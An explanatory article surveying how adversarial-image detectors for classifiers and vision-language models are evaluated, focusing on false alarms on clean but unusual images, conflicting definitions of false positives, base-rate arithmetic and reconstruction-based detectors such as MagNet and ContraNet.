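# Evaluating Adversarial Defences on Out-of-Distribution Images Across Several Domains

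## Attacked images, unusual images and the detectors that must tell them apart

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog". An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered so that the model returns a wrong label, or a specific label the attacker chose. The changes are usually too faint for a person to notice. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) gives the standard example of a slightly modified picture of a dog that a model confidently labels a cat. Vision-language models, which relate images to text, are vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

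One defence is to put a detector beside the model to flag attacked images and let clean ones through. An image is clean if nobody altered it to fool a model. A pencil sketch, a scan of a faded print and a heavily compressed photograph are all clean, but they differ from the ordinary photographs on which engineers tend to build and tune detectors. A detector that mistakes unusual images for attacked ones can still do well on ordinary photographs. This mistake is hard to test for, partly because researchers who study attacks and those who study unusual images use the same words with opposite meanings.

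### The perturbation and its budget

An attack needs some limit. Without one, an attacker could paint a cat over the dog, and the model's new answer would be right. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of where attacks and unusual inputs meet, write the definition like this:

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original image, δ the perturbation, f the classifier and ε the maximum perturbation size. The value of p determines how that size is measured. The most common choice, p = ∞, uses the largest change anywhere in the image.

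A digital image usually stores each pixel as three numbers (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all the numbers at once, which means 3,072 of them in an image of 32 by 32 pixels and 150,528 in one of 224 by 224. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) uses 3/255 for attacks on CLIP, a vision-language model that labels an image by comparing it with written class names.

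Researchers most often use an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget and works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the classifier's error. It then moves every value slightly in that direction, pulls any that exceed the budget back within it, and repeats.

Computing an adversarial perturbation directly on a model requires access to its internals, which makes it a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can only send queries and see the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target. Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer the most realistic threat, since companies guard their models' parameters and can limit queries.

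A detector's performance also depends on what the attacker knows about it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and targets the model and the detector together. In Wan and Yang's threat model, the attacks are designed only to cause misclassification, and each detector scores the finished images afterwards. A high detection rate on these images therefore doesn't show how well the detector would perform against someone trying to evade it.

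### Robust training, purification and detection

Robust training puts attacked images into the training data so that the classifier learns to label them correctly, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robustly trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model was 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.28% accurate under attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5% on clean images. On ImageNet, with a smaller budget of 4/255, the 30 robust models averaged about 73% on clean images and 47% under attack.

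Purification cleans the classifier's input and leaves the classifier itself unchanged. *NADD* (2026), a paper on one such method, describes the general scheme. A generative model (one that can produce images) redraws the incoming picture to remove any perturbation, and the classifier then labels the redrawn version. One reason to want an alternative to robust training, according to the paper, is that robust training does worse against kinds of attack absent from the training set.

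In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review of detectors, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) distinguish defences by their aim. Robust training and purification should give an image and its attacked copy the same label, whereas a detector should tell the two apart and does not try to recover the right label. They think detectors are useful even alongside a robust classifier, because if the robust model and the ordinary one disagree about an image, someone will want to know whether an attack is the reason.

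Many detectors look for some kind of disagreement and can be called "consistency detectors". Some test generative consistency by comparing the image with a version redrawn by a generative model. Others test semantic consistency, meaning whether the image shows what the model's label or caption describes. Others compare the model's responses with a set of expected ones. All of them rely on data to define what a normal image looks like.

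### Familiar and unusual images

An image is in-distribution if it resembles the data used to build and calibrate the model or detector, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detecting OOD images, gives a formal definition. Roughly, a collection of images is OOD relative to a reference collection if almost all of its images lie where the reference collection has almost none. The paper's example is a car relative to a dataset of animals.

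The car is a case of semantic shift, since its content belongs to none of the model's classes. Covariate shift keeps the classes and changes their appearance, as when a classifier of animal photographs receives a pencil sketch of a dog. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, defines semantic shift as having no overlap between the test labels and the training labels. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes but the relation between image and label does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the everyday example of a model trained on daytime images that has to work at night.

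The meaning of "OOD" varies. Zhang and colleagues reserve it for semantic shift, so they count a blurry photo of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. The wider sense is more useful for testing an attack detector. The sketch and the car both differ from the calibration data, but they are clean, so the detector should accept them.

Karunanayake and colleagues classify adversarial perturbations as a form of covariate shift. They place them at the near end of a scale that continues through changes of style to changes of domain (a family of images with a common source or look, such as drawings or X-rays). In their scheme, malicious intent sets the perturbations apart from the other shifts, but a detector receives only pixels and has to infer the intent from them.

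### Four cases

Crossing familiar and unusual with clean and attacked gives the grid that an evaluation has to fill.

| | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Photograph of a dog: pass | The same photograph with a perturbation: flag |
| **Unusual** | Sketch of a dog, or photograph of a car: pass | The sketch with a perturbation: flag |

Karunanayake and colleagues use the same four cases to describe a different task, robust OOD detection. Here the system should forward every in-distribution image to the classifier and discard every OOD image, whether or not the image has been attacked. The attacks in this setting target the OOD detector. An ideal system of this kind and an ideal attack detector would both accept the clean photograph of the dog and reject the attacked sketch, but they would give opposite results for the attacked photograph and the clean sketch. The survey also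 covers methods that raise a single alarm for both attacks and OOD inputs, and these are designed to flag a clean OOD image such as the car.

Counting attacks on unusual images takes some care. Wan and Yang count an attack only if the classifier was right before the perturbation and wrong after it, and Aldahdooh and colleagues likewise compute detection rates on successful attacks only. This rule still works for a sketch that the classifier recognised before the attack, but it has no obvious meaning for a car shown to an animal classifier, because none of the classifier's labels is correct.

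### Ten images and a threshold

Most detectors reduce an image to a single number, called a score. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), as in much of this literature, a higher score means that an attack is more likely. The scores below are invented for a detector that protects an animal classifier.

| Image | Case | Score |
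|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | clean, familiar | 0.05 |
| Photograph of a cat | clean, familiar | 0.15 |
| Photograph of a horse | clean, familiar | 0.30 |
| Sketch of a dog | clean, unusual | 0.55 |
| Photograph of a car | clean, unusual | 0.70 |
| Sketch of a cat | attacked, unusual | 0.40 |
| Photograph of a horse | attacked, familiar | 0.60 |
| Photograph of a bird | attacked, familiar | 0.75 |
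| Photograph of a dog | attacked, familiar | 0.85 |
| Photograph of a cat | attacked, familiar | 0.95 |

A clean sketch might get a high score from Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector. One part of the detector measures how far an image's responses to a fixed set of text prompts are from those of clean training images. An attack can increase this distance, and presumably a pencil drawing style can too.

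The detector raises an alarm when an image scores above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags four of the five attacked images, a true positive rate (TPR) of 80%, and two of the five clean ones, a false positive rate (FPR) of 40%. Both false alarms are on unusual images, a sketch and a car, so the FPR is 100% on the unusual clean images and 0% on the familiar ones. Raising the threshold to 0.72 clears the sketch and the car, but the detector also misses the attacked horse and the TPR drops to 60%. When a clean image scores higher than an attacked one, any threshold that clears the clean image also misses the attacked one, and Wan and Yang start from this problem.

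AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. The attacked image scores higher in 22 of the table's 25 such pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. When the attacked images are compared with only the three familiar photographs, AUROC is 1.0, but it falls to 0.7 against the sketch and the car, where guessing would give 0.5. A good overall AUROC can therefore hide poor performance on one group of images. It can also be high while the detector fails at the strict thresholds that people want to use, because those depend on the few clean images with the highest scores.

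Developers don't know in advance which attacks they will face, so they often set the detection threshold from clean images alone. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to score a set of clean images and choose the threshold so that only a small share of them, such as 2%, score above it. A frozen threshold is one that developers set this way and then apply unchanged to every domain.

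Suppose they calibrate on the three familiar photographs and freeze the threshold at 0.35. The detector then flags every attacked image and passes every familiar photograph. An evaluation without unusual clean images would give a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%, even though the detector also flags the sketch and the car. Wan and Yang's calibration comes with a mathematical guarantee on the FPR, and they state explicitly that calibrating on images from one source gives a guarantee for that source. How much harm the extra false alarms do also depends on the base rate, the share of incoming images that are attacked.

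### Two meanings of "false positive"

Someone who works on OOD detection, given the same scores, would set the attacked pictures aside and look at the five clean ones, because their task is to find unusual images. At a threshold of 0.35, the detector accepts all three familiar photographs and rejects the sketch and the car. If both count as OOD, the detector makes no errors on these five images, and its false positive rate, as that field usually defines it, is 0%. A researcher on attacks would report a false positive rate of 100% for the same two images at the same threshold.

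This measure is usually called FPR95. *In or Out?* (2023), a paper on evaluating OOD detectors, defines it as the share of OOD images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same convention, with in-distribution images as the "positives". A false positive under this convention is an OOD image that the detector accepts, whereas in attack detection Aldahdooh and colleagues define it as a clean image that the detector flags as an attack.

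Even within OOD research, the meaning of "positive" varies. The first version of the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) treated in-distribution images as positive, but version 1.5, a year later, treated OOD images as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that papers in the field cite one another while switching between the two meanings without making this clear.

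| Source | "Positive" means | A false positive is |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenOOD*, *In or Out?* | in-distribution | an OOD image that the detector accepts |
| Zhang and colleagues | OOD | an in-distribution image that the detector flags |
| Karunanayake and colleagues | in-distribution or unattacked | an OOD or attacked image that the detector accepts |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues, Wan and Yang | attacked | a clean image that the detector flags |

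The survey by Karunanayake and colleagues is the most likely to confuse readers, because it also covers attacks. Its false positive rate for attacked inputs is the share of attacks that the detector misses.

One rate can be converted into the other only when both use the same score, the same clean OOD images and the same threshold, because the share accepted and the share flagged then add up to 100%. An OOD detector with an FPR95 of 30% on a set of clean images (as *In or Out?* defines it) would, if used as an attack alarm, flag the other 70% of them, along with 5% of familiar images. A better OOD detector would therefore raise more false alarms on clean OOD images. Detectors from different papers seldom share the score, the images or the threshold, so this conversion doesn't help compare them.

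Swapping the positive and negative classes and reversing the score doesn't change AUROC. But AUROC measures how well a detector separates familiar images from unusual ones in OOD papers, and clean images from attacked ones in attack papers.

The two fields have more similar goals for covariate shift. *ClusterMine* (2025) describes the ideal OOD detector as sensitive to semantic shift and robust to covariate shift, so it would flag the car and pass the sketch. Zhang and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by adding corrupted and restyled images to the in-distribution side, and found it a significant challenge for every approach then available.

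Wan and Yang report false alarms on 27 of 100,000 clean ImageNet images, or 0.027%. As *In or Out?* uses the term, an FPR95 of 0.027% would instead mean that a detector rejected nearly every unusual image it received.

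## Why false positives on clean but unusual images matter so much

Most images that reach a working classifier are clean, so a detector has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch an attack. The share of its alarms that are real depends on the base rate of attacks as well as on its error rates.

### From error rates to alarms

Suppose a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% checks a million images, of which one in 1,000 is attacked. It flags 900 of the 1,000 attacked images and 99,900 of the 999,000 clean ones, so about 0.9% of its 100,800 alarms are real attacks.

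Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any base rate π:

P(attacked | alarm) = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Researchers call this probability the detector's precision. For half the alarms to be real, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so the FPR has to be π · TPR / (1 − π). With the numbers above, that is 0.0009 / 0.999, or about 0.09%. The detector would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of about 110. Catching more attacks would barely help, since even a TPR of 100% would raise the precision to only 1%.

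The table shows the precision of a detector that catches 90% of attacks.

| Attacked images | FPR 10% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

This argument is well known in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) begins with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, only about 1% of those who test positive are ill. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

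Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day, with two break-ins that each leave traces in ten records. Even if a detector caught every break-in, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how useful such a detector can be. More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the problem remained, and urged researchers to study false positives as closely as true ones.

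The figure of one attacked image in 1,000 is an assumption with some support. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, searched about four million images from two Chinese social platforms for pornographic advertisements that spammers had altered to get past automatic filters. They found just over 4,000, or about one in 1,000. Their search tool missed some, so the true share was probably a little higher. However, these alterations were visible, such as blurring and added noise. At the time, the researchers knew of no real-world use of the nearly invisible perturbations that most laboratory studies examine, which could be much rarer. The base rate can also jump, since a single spam campaign used 1,325 of the altered images. If one image in ten were attacked during such a burst, even the detector with an FPR of 10% would be right about half the time it flagged an image.

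Attacks are usually far more common in test sets than in deployment. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In the paper's own tests, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions contained attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. These detectors read logs of tool calls, not images, but the same arithmetic applies to image detectors.

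### When a few images cause most of the false alarms

Wan and Yang's FPR on ImageNet photographs is well below the 0.09% limit, but real traffic is a mixture.

Suppose that 95% of clean images are ordinary photographs and 5% are unusual images, and that a detector's false positive rate is 1% on the ordinary ones and 40% on the unusual ones. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Clean images | Number | FPR | False alarms | Share of false alarms |
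|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95,000 | 1% | 950 | 32% |
| Unusual | 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 | 68% |
| All | 100,000 | 2.95% | 2,950 | 100% |

The unusual images make up 5% of the traffic but cause about two thirds of the false alarms. At the same false positive rates for unusual and ordinary images, the unusual ones would cause half of the false alarms even if they made up only 2.4% of the traffic. Even if the detector never flagged a clean ordinary photograph, the unusual images would keep the overall FPR at 2%, about 22 times the limit of 0.09%.

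An alarm is also much weaker evidence of an attack when the image is unusual. If attackers target one in 1,000 images among both ordinary photographs and unusual images, and the detector catches 90% of attacks in each group, about one alarm in 12 is real for ordinary photographs, compared with about one in 445 for unusual images.

Abbasi and colleagues measured a similar effect in their agent logs. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless cases chosen to be difficult. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A precision figure therefore means little without a description of the clean cases used to calculate it.

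A test can miss this problem if its clean data are too uniform. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson suspected that this had happened in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Detection rates fell sharply on new attacks, but false alarms didn't rise to match. Axelsson thought the organisers had changed the attacks between training and testing but kept the same kind of background traffic, so the detectors weren't tested on anything both new and harmless. The data weren't available to check this. An image benchmark with ten kinds of attack and one kind of photograph would have the same weakness.

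### Who gets the false alarms

False alarms also fall unevenly on people, because one person's images tend to come from one source. At the rates above, an illustrator who uploads 20 drawings can expect eight false alarms, while someone who uploads 20 ordinary snapshots can expect 0.2. If the detector reacts to the characteristic noise of a clinic's uncommon scanner, it may flag nearly every image the clinic sends, and the staff can't simply take the images differently. Owners of rare cameras or old microscopes could have the same problem.

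Acting only after several alarms from the same account protects the person with the snapshots but does almost nothing for the illustrator. If the alarms on different images are independent, the chance of at least three in 20 uploads is about 0.1% for the snapshots and 99.6% for the drawings. A rule meant to identify persistent attackers would also flag people who consistently make unusual images.

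The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, note that an extra identity check to guard against faked voices and faces in calls may be acceptable in one setting and too disruptive in another. They want evaluations to report the share of harmless interactions that a defence lets through, as well as its precision at a stated base rate. Otherwise, a system could score well on preventing attacks by interrupting everyone. A false alarm might briefly delay the illustrator or block their account, while at the clinic even a delay could be serious if a patient is waiting for a result.

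### When operators stop listening

Frequent false alarms can also make people stop trusting a detector. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection and turned to research on industrial plants and large ships. It suggested that most operators would have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. If one image in 1,000 is attacked, more than 99% of the warnings from the detector with an FPR of 10% are false.

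Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, studied how analysts in security operations centres, which monitor organisations' networks, view the alarms they receive. They concluded that analysts need alarms to be reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable to check them quickly, and that better alarms would reduce what they call "alarm burnout". An anomaly score on its own gives an analyst very little to check.

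Some security researchers would rather have analysts sift through false alarms than risk missing an attack. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) argues for this even though the malicious-command detector it describes produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they traced to the base rate.

That is reasonable if the analysts have enough time and can recognise an attack. In the example of a million images, the detector raises 100,800 alarms. Checking them at 30 seconds each would take 840 hours, or 105 eight-hour shifts, to find 900 attacks.

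People may also misjudge the same images that a detector does. In *Hide and Seek* (2022), participants looked for attacked images, with clean examples for comparison in one experiment and without them in another. Without the examples, they caught more attacks but also flagged more clean images. The most naturally suspicious dataset was MNIST-M, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where the error rate was 30.3% with clean examples and 48.8% without. Reviewers who know only ordinary photographs may therefore be poor judges of an unfamiliar kind of scan.

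Operators may decide to ignore alarms on unusual images, which cause the most trouble. In the mixed-traffic example, this would remove 68% of the false alarms and lose only 5% of the detections if attackers targeted all images equally. But attackers choose which images to perturb, and once they learn that operators ignore alarms on drawings, they can attack drawings. Axelsson cites old advice to get past a burglar alarm during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

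### When an alarm on a clean image is useful

There is a strong case against counting every alarm on a clean image as a mistake, as we have so far, because classifiers are often wrong about unusual images. An alarm on a sketch of a dog may be useful if the classifier has labelled it a cat, even though nobody tampered with the sketch.

*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) builds this idea into the task. Under its definition, a detector should accept an image if the classifier that will receive it labels it correctly, and reject it otherwise. The detector should therefore accept some sketches and reject others, and reject ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong. It should always reject a car sent to an animal classifier.

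They tested classifiers on ImageNet-Sketch and on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons. Both use ImageNet's classes. They also tried a simple detector that flags an image when the classifier's highest class probability is low, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. The table converts their "false positive rate", the share of unusual images accepted, into the share flagged.

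| Classifier | Sketches: correct | Sketches: flagged | Renditions: correct | Renditions: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained on ImageNet | 24.1% | 34.3% | 36.2% | 28.4% |
| CLIP, ResNet50 version | 35.5% | 21.6% | 60.6% | 7.7% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 version | 59.6% | 12.6% | 87.7% | 3.9% |

By Averly and Chao's standard, an alarm on a randomly chosen sketch would have been justified 76% of the time with the first classifier but 40% of the time with the last. With the last classifier, an alarm on a randomly chosen rendition would have been justified only 12% of the time. Better classifiers therefore make alarms on unusual images harder to justify. The simple detector flagged fewer images as the classifier improved, because it used the classifier's confidence. A detector with a separate, fixed definition of a normal image might not adjust in this way.

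The objection can change the earlier example a lot. Suppose the unusual images are all sketches, the classifier is wrong on 5% of ordinary photographs, and the detector raises false alarms at the same rate on images the classifier labels correctly and incorrectly. About 53% of the 2,950 false alarms would then be on mislabelled images if the classifier had the first classifier's accuracy on sketches, and 29% if it had the last one's. The share would be higher for a detector that finds wrong labels better than chance.

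In *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020) tested whether an attack detector could do better than chance. Their detector redraws an image and measures how much the classifier's class probabilities change. They applied it to CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with non-adversarial corruptions, such as noise, blur and brightness changes, at increasing levels of severity. They then compared images whose predictions the corruption had changed from correct to wrong with images whose predictions had stayed the same.

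The detector's average score was 2.91 to 5.87 times higher, depending on severity, for images where the corruption caused an error than for images where it did not. A statistical test also found a difference between the two groups at every severity level. The detector was therefore responding partly to whether the corruption caused an error, not just to an unfamiliar appearance, which supports the objection.

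The result doesn't show how useful the alarms would be in practice. Two groups can have very different averages and still overlap, and the paper gives no alarm rate for either group at a fixed threshold. The unharmed group also includes images that the classifier got wrong both before and after the corruption, since their predictions stayed the same. The classifier was 93.15% accurate on the original images, so it misclassified about 7% of them before any corruption. A blurred photograph also differs much less from the original images than a sketch does.

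### "Unreliable" and "attacked"

One reply to the objection is that an unreliable prediction and an attack call for different responses. Whether the difference matters depends on what the operator does with an alarm.

Some systems respond the same way whatever the cause of the problem. If a hospital sends every flagged scan to a radiologist who reads it from scratch, the cause makes little difference to the patient. The objection holds for these systems, and the relevant base rate becomes the share of images the classifier gets wrong, which may be far higher than one in 1,000. But the attack detector then has to be compared with simpler ways of finding those errors. Averly and Chao found that the classifier's highest class probability generally separated right from wrong answers on restyled images better than more elaborate scores did.

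In some settings, attacks and unreliable predictions call for different responses. After an attack, a platform may suspend the account, keep the image as evidence and search for others from the same sender. After an unreliable prediction, it may ask for a clearer picture or try another model. Mistaking an illustrator's clean drawing for an attack would therefore punish someone who did nothing wrong, while treating an attack as an unreliable prediction would give the attacker another attempt.

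An operator can't tell which response to choose from a single suspicion score. Vacanti and Van Looveren, for example, use one score that is meant to be high for both attacks and harmful corruption. The operator also needs further evidence, or a detector that gives a separate verdict for unreliable images.

An alarm on a clean image that the classifier labels correctly is unjustified on either side of this argument. An evaluation can count these alarms separately by recording the classifier's answer for every clean image and reporting one FPR for the images it labelled correctly and another for those it got wrong. Images with no correct label, such as the car, need a third figure, because an alarm on them is an error for an attack detector but a success by Averly and Chao's standard.

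## Consistency checks by reconstruction, and how they treat unfamiliar images

Many false alarms on unusual images begin when a detector redraws them. A reconstruction-based detector scores the difference between an image, x, and a generative model's version of it, R(x):

s(x) = D(x, R(x))

D measures the difference between the original image and the redrawn one. The method works if the generative model redraws clean images well and attacked ones badly. The model may also redraw a clean image badly if its training data had no images of that kind. Detectors differ in how much of the image they give the model and in how they compare the two versions, so unfamiliar images cause errors at different steps.

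### Reconstruction error

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the training goal, which is to make the average of ‖x − ae(x)‖² over the training images as small as possible. Here ae(x) is the rebuilt image. The training data contain no attacked images. The detector then computes the reconstruction error of each incoming image:

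E(x) = ‖ae(x) − x‖ₚ

The defence rejects the image if E(x) exceeds a threshold that, according to the survey *Security Matters* (2018), comes from a validation set. Images that pass go through an autoencoder again to remove any small perturbation, and the classifier labels the result.

Reconstruction checks are based on the idea that the normal images for a task lie on a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images, and that attacked images lie off it. The reconstruction error estimates an image's distance from this surface. But the autoencoder learns the surface from its training images, so a pencil sketch may be far from a surface learned from photographs. Any pencil strokes that the autoencoder's code can't represent disappear from the reconstruction and add to the error.

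Film grain alone could make a clean image score like an attacked one. In CIFAR-10 experiments with an attack budget of 8/255, Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured an L2 distance of about 1.1 between attacked images and their originals, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Random grain with a standard deviation of 5 (out of 255) moves such an image, which has 3,072 colour values, by about (5/255) × √3072, or also about 1.1. An autoencoder that smoothed away both the grain and the perturbation would give the two images similar scores.

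MagNet has a second detector that compares the classifier's answers instead of the pixels. If p is the list of class probabilities for the original image and q the list for the rebuilt one, the score is their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the score is zero when the two are identical. Vacanti and Van Looveren's detector works on the same principle. Grain that doesn't affect the classifier no longer affects the score, and Meng and Chen found this kind of detector more sensitive to powerful attacks. An unfamiliar image can still cause trouble, because if the classifier gives "dog" and "cat" similar probabilities for a sketch, slight changes in the reconstruction may switch its prediction.

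Meng and Chen's definitions also affect what counts as a mistake. They call an example normal if the process that produces images for the task would generate it with non-negligible probability. For a classifier of handwritten digits, a picture of a tiger isn't normal. Their account of adversarial examples includes images that contain no digit, which the detector is supposed to reject. By their definitions, the detector is therefore right to flag an untouched photograph of a tiger, and doing so can't raise the false positive rate, which they measure only on normal examples.

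### Drawing what the label says

MagNet's autoencoder reconstructs an image without using the classifier's label. Other detectors reconstruct the image as an example of the class the classifier chose, so a wrong label produces a reconstruction that doesn't match the input.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, did this with a capsule network. For each class, this kind of classifier produces a vector, v, describing how an object of that class appears in the image. The detector keeps the vector for the predicted class, f(x), sets the others to zero, and passes the result to a small network, r, that draws the image. The score is the distance between the drawing and the original:

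d(x) = ‖r(v_f(x)) − x‖₂

On ordinary MNIST handwritten digits, reconstructions from the correct class's vector were much closer to the original image than those from other classes' vectors. The researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of distances on clean validation images, which fixes the false positive rate on familiar images at 5%.

ContraNet, which Yang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is Not What the Network Infers*, introduced, uses a more powerful generator:

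x′ = G(E(x), C(x))

The encoder E summarises low-level features such as colours and textures. The classifier C assigns a label, and the generator G produces an image with those features that matches that label. In the paper's example, an attack makes the classifier label a traffic sign about vehicles over 3.5 tonnes as an 80 km/h speed limit. The generator then produces a speed-limit sign, which plainly differs from the input.

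ContraNet makes three checks and rejects the input if any of them fails. The first compares the original and redrawn images using structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure. The second uses a network trained to tell matching pairs of original and redrawn images from mismatched ones. The third uses a network that takes only the redrawn image as input and rejects it if it seems unrealistic. On CIFAR-10, with thresholds set for an FPR of 5%, ContraNet caught 92.6% of PGD attacks by attackers who didn't know about the detector.

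Suppose someone sends a clean photograph of an elephant to a classifier with CIFAR-10's ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck).

1. The classifier has to choose one of the ten, and chooses "horse".
2. The encoder records grey skin and green grass.
3. The generator draws a grey horse on grass.
4. The comparison finds that the trunk and ears have gone, and the detector raises an alarm.

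The error occurs at the first step. No label would have been right, so the generator could only have drawn the wrong thing, and a mismatch was certain before the comparison began. An attacked photograph of a deer with the label "horse" produces the same kind of mismatch, since the generator draws a horse in the deer's colours. The mismatch alone doesn't show which of the two images someone has tampered with. (A generator that draws from free text could at least draw an elephant if the caption mentioned one.)

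The generator might avoid this if the encoder passed on enough detail to redraw the elephant whatever the label. But then it could also redraw the attacked deer as a deer, and the detector would miss the attack. Yang and colleagues fed the label into many layers of the generator to strengthen its influence on the drawing. As the drawing follows the label more closely, the detector gets better at catching attacks, and it also flags clean images from outside its classes more reliably.

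Even when the classifier labels a sketch of a horse correctly, the generator may reconstruct it badly if it has learned to produce only photographs. ContraNet also runs three checks and flags a sketch that fails any of them. If each check wrongly rejected 20% of sketches, independently of the others, ContraNet would flag 49% of them.

Yang and colleagues trained and tested ContraNet separately on MNIST, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, so they didn't measure its false positive rate on unfamiliar kinds of image. They examined some of its false positives on familiar data and found that these unattacked images were corrupted to some degree and hard even for people to recognise.

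### Corrupted digits that people can read

Qin and colleagues tested their detector on Corrupted MNIST, which contains handwritten digits altered in 17 ways, including fog, inverted colours and added zigzag lines. These changes don't seem to affect how well people read the digits. They report that the three models tested could "almost always detect these distributional shifts". They present this as evidence that the method works as a general OOD detector, but if the purpose is to detect attacks, each of these detections is a false positive.

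The published figures give the share of corrupted digits that the network misread, and the share that it misread and the detector failed to flag. The difference between the two is the minimum share that the detector flagged. These figures don't show that the detector flagged nearly all the corrupted digits. The table gives the minimum for the capsule network.

| Corruption | Misread | Misread and not flagged | Flagged, at least |
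|---|---|---|---|
| Changed contrast | 92.0% | 0.0% | 92.0% |
| Inverted colours | 91.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| Fog | 83.7% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Frost | 70.6% | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Edges only | 21.5% | 0.0% | 21.5% |
| Blur | 10.3% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Rotation | 6.5% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| JPEG compression | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

On average across the 17 corruptions, the detector flagged at least 26% of the digits, including 98% of those the network misclassified. The figures do not include how many correctly classified digits it flagged. For JPEG compression, the actual false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 99.6%.

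Averly and Chao's standard justifies the alarms on misread digits. Qin and colleagues similarly wanted a model either to keep making reliable predictions on corrupted images or to detect the change. But a network's failure to read a foggy 7 that a person can read is still not evidence of an attack.

The same table also shows the opposite failure. Another model, a more ordinary network, redrew the digit from all its features, not just those of the predicted class. When the contrast was changed, it misread 73.4% of the digits, and the detector missed most of these errors. The undetected errors made up 49.4% of all the digits.

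The method also has a problem with photographs. Qin and colleagues point out that two photographs can show the same thing and still be far apart in pixel distance. They also doubt that it makes sense to redraw a whole ImageNet photograph from a description of one object, because the picture contains other objects and a background. A photograph of a familiar dog could therefore get a high score because the building behind it is unfamiliar.

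### Redrawing a street from a map of its objects

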